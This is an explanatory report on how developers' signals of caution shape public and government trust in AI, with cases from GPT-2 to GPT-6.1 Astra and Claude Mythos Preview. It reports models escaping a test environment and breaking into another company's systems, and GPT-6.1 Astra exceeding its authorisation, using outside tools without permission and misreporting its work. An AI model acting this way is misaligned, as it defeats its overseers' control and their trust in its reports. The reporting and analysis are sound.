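# Public trust in AI developers: how users and governments respond to signs of caution

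## What trust in AI developers is and why it matters for governance

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Very few people outside these companies can examine a new model before its release or read the company's full test results. Users, voters and officials therefore judge a developer partly by what it says about danger, what it releases or holds back, which rules it writes for itself and which it asks governments to write. A signal of caution is a public statement or act by which a developer shows that it takes the risks of its technology seriously.

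Developers have long known more about their AI systems than regulators do, and they acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gave "large information asymmetries between developers and regulators" as one reason conventional regulation might work less well for AI. Seven years later, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, developers still did much of their own safety testing, so the maker of a model was often also its main assessor.

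How much weight to give such signals became a pressing question in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on the 12th the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Four days later, ABC News added in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. People following the news had to decide how far to believe the four companies based on little more than their words and past behaviour.

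### What trust means

Research on organisations uses a narrower idea of trust than everyday speech does. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. A business that builds its software on a developer's model accepts this vulnerability, because it loses money if the model fails. Someone who never uses a chatbot fits the definition less well, because an AI accident could harm them too but they never chose the exposure. Their trust or distrust shows mainly in what they want the government to do.

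Trust also differs from cooperation. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish the colleague for any misconduct. Control by a third party removes much of the vulnerability, and with it the need for trust. Similarly, a customer may buy from a company they think unscrupulous because the law would penalize the company for cheating. Trust also differs from predictability. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the manager's reaction but won't trust the manager with bad news.

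*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the person trusting, and trustworthiness as the trusted party's ability to keep a particular "contract", which can be any explicit or implicit expectation. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when it matches how the trusted party actually behaves.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. This is stricter than requiring trust and trustworthiness to match. Their example is a user who trusts a program's predictions because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, since both come from large budgets, but if someone secretly made the predictions worse, this user's trust would not change. They wrote about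 AI models, but the same test can be applied to companies. Suppose a customer trusts a developer because its chief executive sounds worried. If the customer would not notice the company cutting its safety work while the chief executive went on sounding worried, the trust is unwarranted in this strict sense, even if the company happens to be careful today. A survey that only asks people whether they trust a developer cannot show whether their trust is warranted in this sense.

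What would give people grounds for trust? Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates in earlier research to three.

- Ability is competence in a specific domain. A company may be very good at building models and much less good at containing them.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting party believes that the other wishes them well, apart from any profit motive. This is an awkward test for a company that sells a product.
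- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. People infer it from consistency over time, from what credible third parties report, and from whether deeds match words.

A shortfall in any one of these can undermine trust. The theory also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have learned much about each other's goodwill. Most people have no real relationship with an AI developer and may never have one, so by this reasoning, whether its actions match its words should matter a good deal to them. This is an extrapolation, since the theory concerns individuals who work together.

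The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that raising trust is the wrong goal. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill thinks people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether a given party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. A sensible person asked "do you trust fishmongers?" would reply "to do what?" The same reply suits a question about AI companies, because someone can reasonably trust a developer to keep its service running without trusting it to stop training a profitable model.

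O'Neill thinks a party can offer evidence of its trustworthiness, and gives the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, which would be foolish if the socks were bad. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge has put online, O'Neill argues that people with guarantees or proofs don't need trust, and that people need trust because guarantees are always incomplete. Even an inspector has to be trusted by somebody. In a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be valuable to people who dupe others.

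### Trust as a resource

Trust matters commercially and politically as well as morally, because a developer gains from being trusted whether or not it deserves to be.

The clearest benefit of public trust for AI developers is wider adoption. A commentator in IPS Journal argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can justify their valuations only if they win more users, persuade businesses and government agencies to buy, and secure permits for new data centres. Public attitudes affect all three, permits most directly, because local residents can object to a data centre even if they never use the services it runs.

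Trust may also lead to lighter regulation. The same commentator notes that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A trusted industry does not necessarily escape regulation, but companies and officials sometimes act as if it might. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that created no new legal duties. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's measures were meant to give customers and the public greater confidence in advanced AI.

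Trust would also affect how far officials rely on what AI developers tell them. Size probably explains much of developers' access to officials, because a government that wants to know what the largest models can do has to talk to the companies that own them, whether or not it trusts them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met the US government at the White House in August 2026 to discuss the regulation of frontier models, and that smaller companies complained that the resulting rulebook was private. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology noted in a commentary with the same title that the plan came out in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive,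 Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

An industry can lose public trust even when most experts consider its products safe. The public had high confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s. By 2020, according to IPS Journal, only 27% of Americans thought genetically modified food was safe, compared with about 88% of surveyed scientists. Belief in a product's safety is not quite the same as trust in its makers. But most people cannot evaluate the evidence on modified crops or a safety claim about a language model, so they rely on their opinion of the institutions involved. The OpenAI researchers warned in 2019 that one company's failure could also damage public trust in the whole industry, which gives each developer a stake in its rivals' behaviour.

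Low trust in AI companies is a problem for governance because no other party clearly has the public's trust instead. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys and found broad support for regulating AI in the United States and Britain, but also doubt that either companies or governments could do it well alone. Only 31% of people in the United States trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered by Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Dreksler and colleagues warn that ignoring public opinion could make governance less legitimate and less effective.

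### Kinds of signal

Developers signal caution in at least six ways.

- Warnings: on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.
- Safety frameworks, which are a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them: Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.
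- Delayed or restricted release: in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its skill at finding security flaws, a choice defended by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.
- Joint pledges: in the September 2026 accord six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
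- Calls for regulation: in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI urged the US government to build a federal framework on the safety laws of several states.
- Invited outside tests: Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

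Different signs of caution overlap in practice. Amodei's essay of 12 September was a warning, an appeal to rivals and an invitation to evaluators. The signs also differ in what they would cost a company that did not mean them. A warning costs almost nothing, so economists would call it cheap talk, while holding back a finished product can mean giving up revenue.

### GPT-2, the early precedent

Most of the present argument took shape in 2019 over GPT-2, a model that is tiny by current standards. OpenAI announced it on 14 February. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to generate deceptive, biased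 or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment, said that OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who went on to found Anthropic in 2021, were co-authors of the paper.

OpenAI then used a staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time between them to study misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, and meanwhile shared larger versions with selected partners. The full model came out in November.

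Critics objected from the start. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but faulted the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. By March, a former OpenAI intern writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) was discussing accusations that the company's real motive was to generate hype.

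OpenAI's later reporting partly supports both sides. The company had promised to discuss the strategy again in six months and did so in August, and people tend to read that kind of follow-through as integrity. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI noted that developers such as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. It also disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. The restraint had therefore spread to some degree along with the capability.

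The reasons for the final release were mixed too. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, the full version scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but that it could not be aware of every threat. Outsiders could not tell whether careful handling had averted a danger or the danger had never been large, because the finding fits both explanations equally well. OpenAI also acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

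### Three positions and five questions

There are now three competing views of signs of caution from AI developers. The first is that they are a useful basis for governance, because they help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones and reward the careful. The second is that they are marketing or political strategy that sells the product's power and wins developers influence over the rules. The third is that sincerity does not matter, and that checks by people who do not depend on the developer's word should replace trust. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by believing that Amodei is sincere while still wanting independent inspections.

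Five questions of fact divide them:

1. Do signals of caution raise public trust in the developer, or do they mainly spread alarm about the technology?
2. Do users act on them, by choosing or paying for the products of developers they consider careful?
3. Does voluntary restraint weaken the public's demand for law, or strengthen it?
4. Do the signals move governments, and if so, towards binding rules or towards leaving the companies to police themselves?
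5. Do developers behave as their signals lead people to expect, including when that costs them money or a lead over a rival?

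## The case that signalled caution earns useful trust

People who defend signals of caution usually argue that some acts involve sacrifices that a developer that cared little about safety would not make. Outsiders who see such an act can therefore learn something about the company without taking it at its word or inspecting its models.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer politically, financially or in reputation if it backs down. They worried mostly about governments misreading one another's AI programmes and drifting into conflict, but one of their three case studies concerns companies that build large language models. In CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*,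 they recommend costly signals when trust is low, and most of the public has little trust in AI companies.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, wants outsiders to be highly confident that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that they would get early warning if its intentions changed. But he explains that the evidence for all this may expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements. The same AI system can also serve harmless and harmful ends, so inspecting it reveals less about how it will be used than inspecting a missile would. Outsiders therefore need evidence that doesn't require full disclosure, and costly signals are one source of it.

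### How a signal separates the careful from the careless

The model behind these arguments comes from economics. It needs two kinds of developer, careful and careless, and an audience that cannot tell which is which. Let B be what a developer gains if the audience comes to believe that it is careful, for example extra customers or lighter regulation. A developer sends a signal if B is greater than what the signal costs it. The signal then separates the two kinds when

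cost to a careful developer < B < cost to a careless developer.

Suppose that B, the benefit of being trusted, is 100, and that delaying a model costs a careful developer 60 and a careless one 140. The careful developer gains 40 by delaying. The careless one would lose 40, so it releases its model on time, and the audience can tell the two apart by seeing who delays. Now suppose that both can issue a press release about their commitment to safety, at a cost of 5 each. Either would gain 95 if the audience believed it, so both issue one, and an alert audience learns nothing from this cheap talk.

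A delay is an informative signal of caution only if it costs a careful developer less than a careless one. If it cost both 60, both would delay. There are some reasons to expect a difference. A careful developer has less to repair before its model can pass a demanding test, so its delays are shorter. It also places more value on preventing accidents, which offsets part of the revenue it loses by waiting. But much of the cost of waiting has nothing to do with care. A rich company with a comfortable lead can more easily afford to wait than a conscientious one that is running out of money, and an audience that ignores this will mistake the rich company's wealth for care.

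In the example, the delay distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only while B, the value of trust, is between 60 and 140. If trust is worth just 50, even careful developers will not delay, because they would lose 60 by doing so. If trust is worth 150, perhaps because a company is about to sell shares to the public, the careless developer delays as well and gains 10 overall. A signal that worked when few people cared about AI safety could therefore stop working once a reputation for safety became valuable enough.

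### How far a signal should move opinion

With most real signals, some careful developers will not send the signal and some careless ones will, so a sensible observer revises an opinion by degrees. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. If 30 out of 100 developers are careful, someone who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it is careful at 30%.

Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are careful and 70 are careless, and that 80% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones publish a statement of safety principles. Then 24 careful and 42 careless developers publish one, so a developer that publishes has a 24 in 66 chance of being careful, or about 36%. Fewer developers might choose a costly delay, say 60% of the careful and 10% of the careless. Then 18 careful and 7 careless developers delay, so a developer that delays has an 18 in 25 chance of being careful,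 or 72%.

| Signal | Careful senders (of 30) | Careless senders (of 70) | Chance that a sender is careful | Chance that a non-sender is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | 24 | 42 | 36% | 18% |
| Costly delay | 18 | 7 | 72% | 16% |

Fewer careful developers delay than publish a statement, yet a delay is much more informative because it better distinguishes them from other developers. Careful developers are 6 times as likely as others to delay, but only 1.33 times as likely to publish a statement. The last column may help to explain why so many developers publish safety principles. Publishing raises an observer's estimate by only 6 points, but failing to publish lowers it by 12, so a developer might publish mainly to avoid looking worse than its rivals.

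Weak signals can, in principle, add up. Six independent statements of this kind would raise the estimate from 30% to about 71%. But statements from one company are seldom independent, because a communications department that is willing to write one will also be willing to write more.

All these figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Estimating the real ones would require an agreed list of careless developers, which nobody has.

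Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, draws on the study of how signals evolve among animals to reach a similar conclusion about words. Rosenstock argues that explicit promises to behave ethically cannot work on their own as signals of ethical intent, because a signal gets its meaning from a reliable link with behaviour. Companies also do not choose which of their acts the public finds revealing, since anything they visibly do can be read as a signal. Rosenstock adds that developers could game these signals, because once they know which acts win credit, they have a reason to perform those acts without the conduct that used to go with them.

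For Brundage, a large part of the point of signalling caution is to reassure rivals as well as the public. A developer that cannot tell whether its competitors are taking precautions has a reason to cut corners to keep up. If competitors could prove that they were being careful, everyone would have "more breathing room on safety". In the model, a delay by one company lowers the cost of delay for the others, because they lose fewer customers by waiting. The careful developer's cost might fall from 60 to 20, and the careless one's from 140 to 90. Since 90 is less than 100, the careless developer would now delay too, and people could no longer use a delay to tell the two apart. But every company would be delaying, which is what people worried about a race wanted.

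### Four kinds of cost

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds of costly signal, which differ in how well they would expose a careless developer.

A developer *ties its hands* when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. The CSET brief gives the example of a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. Such a promise looks like cheap talk because the developer gives up almost nothing by making it and loses something only by breaking it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a good reputation helps in two ways: audiences more readily believe those who have kept their word before, and those with a good reputation have more to lose by breaking it. The promise works as a signal only if someone would notice a breach and penalise the developer for it.

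*Sunk costs* are those the sender accepts from the start, such as the cost of licensing or of building large testing facilities. A company that builds an evaluation laboratory has spent the money whether or not it later listens to the evaluators. The signal is therefore easy to see, but a company with plenty of cash can buy it fairly easily.

*Installment costs* are those the sender goes on paying in the future. CSET's examples include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. A newer example is OpenAI's monitoring, which it strengthened after models under test escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring of all internal deployments in which models use tools. This takes computing power for as long as the models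 run, and OpenAI could stop at any time. Outsiders could therefore learn something about the company's present priorities if they could see that the monitoring was continuing.

*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender pays upfront but may later recover, as when a developer invests in models whose inner workings people can interpret. These costs can still be a good signal of caution if careful developers recover more of them than careless ones do. A company that acts on the faults its interpretability tools uncover gets more out of the tools than a company that ignores those faults.

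The brief's best-known application of this scheme is to Anthropic's first Claude model. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an installment cost. In their reading, Anthropic gave up possible revenue to show that it would not join the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to have prompted.

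That comparison caused trouble because Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to her that the brief seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising a rival's, and that she had defended it as academic analysis. The quarrel was one of several strains before the board dismissed Altman that month. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board. Altman evidently thought it mattered which company outsiders regarded as the careful one, which is some evidence that B is well above zero.

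This reading of Claude's delay is plausible but less certain than it looks. The strength of a signal depends on what the sender expects to lose when it decides. In 2022 few people foresaw how many customers a chatbot could attract, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than it was. The delay also could not have earned the company much public trust while it lasted, because most of the public had never heard of Claude.

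### If-then commitments

The most systematic way AI developers have bound themselves is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model's release or development if those protections are not ready.

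In Karnofsky's detailed example, the "tripwire" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model.

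People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect protections soon, while those who expect them much later, or never, have to accept little more than the cost of the tests. Test designers can also use the rule to decide what to look for. The rule may change a company's behaviour whether or not outsiders believe in it. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard in time. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the protections that their commitments demand.

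The early frameworks differed in how firmly they tied protections to capabilities. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic linked particular protections to particular levels of capability, while Google DeepMind kept the right to choose protections case by case. This difference matters for signalling because outsiders can catch a developer breaking a promise only if the promise was specific. Testing adds uncertainty, because a model that seems harmless may prove more capable with other prompts, more tools or further training. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that protections take effect as a model approaches the tripwire.

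OpenAI applied a commitment of this type to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI's safety framework required stronger safeguards at that level, both during development and before release. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it planned to restrict the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. The model came out on 3 September.

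The condition was met, and some delay and extra protection followed. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI wrote the rule and can rewrite it. The 2024 version of its framework barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" once protections were in place. The two versions are hard to compare, because OpenAI rated a model together with its protections under the older one and rates its raw capability under the newer one. Still, someone who had read only the 2024 text might have expected a model rated "Critical" to be stopped for longer than it was.

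### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later the same month, OpenAI gave a sign of caution that appeared to require a much larger sacrifice. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Cyprus Mail reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done.

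Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its task and used outside tools and services without asking permission. It also gave misleading accounts of what it had and had not done, more than earlier models did. But it had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that works harder to get past obstacles may also get past limits its users meant it to respect.

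This explanation deserves some weight as evidence because in 2026 OpenAI was admitting to a defect that would worry paying customers. When it held back GPT-2 in 2019, its reason was that people might misuse the model's abilities, which also made the model look capable.

By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up an October upgrade to its best model and a likely highlight of its developer conference, which took place the next day. The timing was also awkward because Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, with no date for resuming. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the training pause followed an incident with a different model, so the two decisions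 count as separate signals, although both arose from the same run of bad news.

Several facts make the loss look smaller. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. On 29 September it also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the cancelled model's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train them to behave better.

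OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November. OpenAI had planned the cancelled release for October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. The new model was better and cheaper than the one already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut its basic prices by 20%.

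As a rough illustration using the signalling model, suppose that a careful developer would lose 60 by abandoning the upgrade for good and a careless one would lose 140, with B still at 100. If a later release recovers more than about 29% of the loss, the careless developer's net loss falls below 100. It would then cancel too, and cancelling would no longer distinguish the two kinds of developer. A better model within seven weeks probably recovers much more than 29%.

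That calculation uses hindsight, and the loss that matters is the one OpenAI expected in September. It could not be sure then that retraining would work, and it had just stopped training its strongest models. But OpenAI kept the base model, so it evidently hoped to sell something built on it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay from the start, and OpenAI wrote in November of holding back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". "Delay" now seems the better word, and delaying a product for a few weeks is a much weaker signal than abandoning it.

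A careless developer in OpenAI's position might also have held the model back. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and business customers do not want software that misreports its own work. If 70% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones would have held the model back in those circumstances, an observer who was 30% confident that OpenAI was careful should become 43% confident. To reach 72%, the observer would have to think a careful developer six times as likely as a careless one to hold the model back, which is hard to believe given the lawsuits and the hearing.

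GPT-6.2 Astra also raises doubt about how strict OpenAI's standard was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, but outsiders would need to see both models' scores on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had relaxed its standard. The company did disclose the regression, which counts in its favour.

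On the day after the announcement, some observers responded much as the theory predicts. A RedState columnist, in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), was suspicious of a former Anthropic researcher's warnings of extinction because a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had been working with him. But the columnist accepted the cancellation as real evidence because OpenAI had "left a product on the table". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought the decision added weight to OpenAI's earlier pauses and gave the company "a fair bit of credit", but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide. Both wrote seven weeks before the successor appeared.

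### What the view needs to be true

The Astra case shows how much the argument depends on the public, who have to see the act, estimate what the company gave up, and revise the estimate when new facts come in. Many more people probably read that OpenAI had scrapped a model in September than worked out in November how little time it had lost. The CSET authors concede that signals can be noisy, and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments.

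Trust must also be limited to the conduct that the signal was about. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of how OpenAI decides what to sell, but much weaker evidence of how it handles models before they go on sale. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, whereas Jain's "extremely high bar" applied to models that OpenAI ships to users.

Customers and officials have to reward caution as well as notice it. If they treat careful and careless developers alike, B is zero and the careful developer loses 60. In Rosenstock's view, cheap signals require no real change in behaviour, while expensive ones may be incompatible with commercial success. A signal expensive enough to ruin the companies that send it would identify the careful developers but also drive them out of the market.

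The hardest condition concerns the future, because the simple model assumes that a careful or careless developer stays that way. Patell and Guest, who write about how the United States might reassure rival states, identify two ways this assumption can fail, and both seem to apply to companies. The sender's aims can change, because new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. The sender's power can also grow until the old penalties seem trivial. Suppose a developer would lose reputation worth 200 by breaking a promise. The promise is credible while the gain from breaking it is 150, but not if a new model raises that gain to 1,000. A careless developer that foresees this can behave well until then. A developer's restraint with a mid-cycle upgrade is therefore better evidence about its next upgrade than about what it would do with a model that could give it a decisive lead over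 its rivals.

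## The case that signalled caution is marketing or political strategy

Costly signals work only if developers benefit from a reputation for care. Sceptics point to this benefit and conclude that developers display caution to gain it. They make three different accusations, which people often treat as one.

- Advertising: a warning that a model is dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful.
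- Regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or regulators to serve an industry or some firms within it: developers call for rules that would burden smaller companies, or companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- Forestalling: developers take voluntary steps so that governments will put off stricter law.

The last two charges, capture and forestalling, are hard to reconcile, because a company supposedly seeks new law in the first case and tries to avoid it in the second. Both could be true of a developer that hoped for one mild federal law in place of many strict state laws. But evidence for one charge is often evidence against the other, so a critic who makes both should explain which laws the developer wants and which it wants to avoid.

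### Warnings as advertising

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing after it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million, but only to customers it has picked. He conceded that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate. Altman was hardly a neutral judge, since he runs one of Anthropic's main competitors and OpenAI had itself held back GPT-2 as too risky in 2019, but he could still be right.

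In the signalling model, a careless developer imitates a careful one when the total gain from delaying exceeds the loss. If announcing the delay also works as advertising, by persuading buyers that the product is unusually powerful, a careless developer may gain by delaying even when a reputation for care would not make up for the loss by itself.

A warning about a model's capabilities works as marketing only if the model lives up to it, at least for long enough to benefit the developer. If outsiders test the model and find it ordinary, the publicity becomes embarrassing. If they find it as capable as the developer claimed, the warning was true and may also have been good advertising. Tests can therefore expose a false warning, but when they confirm one, they don't show why the company gave it.

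### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

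Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

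These terms only partly fit Altman's description. Anthropic did choose its customers, and many of them were companies that could become very large buyers. But it gave away the first $100 million of use. This probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because the company valued the credits at its own prices rather than at the cost of the computing.

No published rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. The company's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who trusts Anthropic can read this as caution beyond what it had promised. A sceptic can reply that, without a rule to check the decision against, outsiders could not tell whether the company would also have withheld a model that was less useful for publicity.

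Partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme at first, which made Anthropic's claims harder to check. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Dario Amodei in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic had begun to loosen the terms the week before, allowing partners to share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies and the public if they allowed time for repairs and left out details that attackers could use.

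Quartz reported that a small group of users got around the restriction on the day of the announcement by accessing the model through an outside vendor's systems.

### Was the capability real?

Security experts began to question Anthropic's claims within a week. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), an article in a Greek daily, collects their main arguments. Marcus Hutchins, who helped to stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, pointed out that Anthropic had spent almost $20,000 to find an OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic itself said attackers could not exploit. He added that OpenBSD has about 0.1% of the market and pays no rewards for reporting bugs, so few people had a reason to look for them. A security blog, Flying Penguin, noticed that the model's 72.4% success rate in attacking flaws in part of the Firefox browser fell to about 4% when the two easiest flaws were excluded. The security company AISLE reproduced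 another of the celebrated findings with eight open-weight models, including a tiny one that was very cheap to run.

Tom's Hardware objected to the headline number because human experts had reviewed only 198 of the model's reports, and Anthropic had extrapolated from their verdicts to the thousands it announced.

Some of these objections were stronger than others. A flaw that lets a stranger crash a firewall is harmful even if it does not let them take control, and finding such flaws has since become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 and $40 per million tokens for a later model in the series, so a search that took $20,000 worth of tokens in April would cost about $6,400. AISLE's small models reproduced a flaw that someone had already found, which is easier than discovering it in a large body of code. The Firefox criticism was sound, so that score reveals little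 about how the model would do against a typical flaw.

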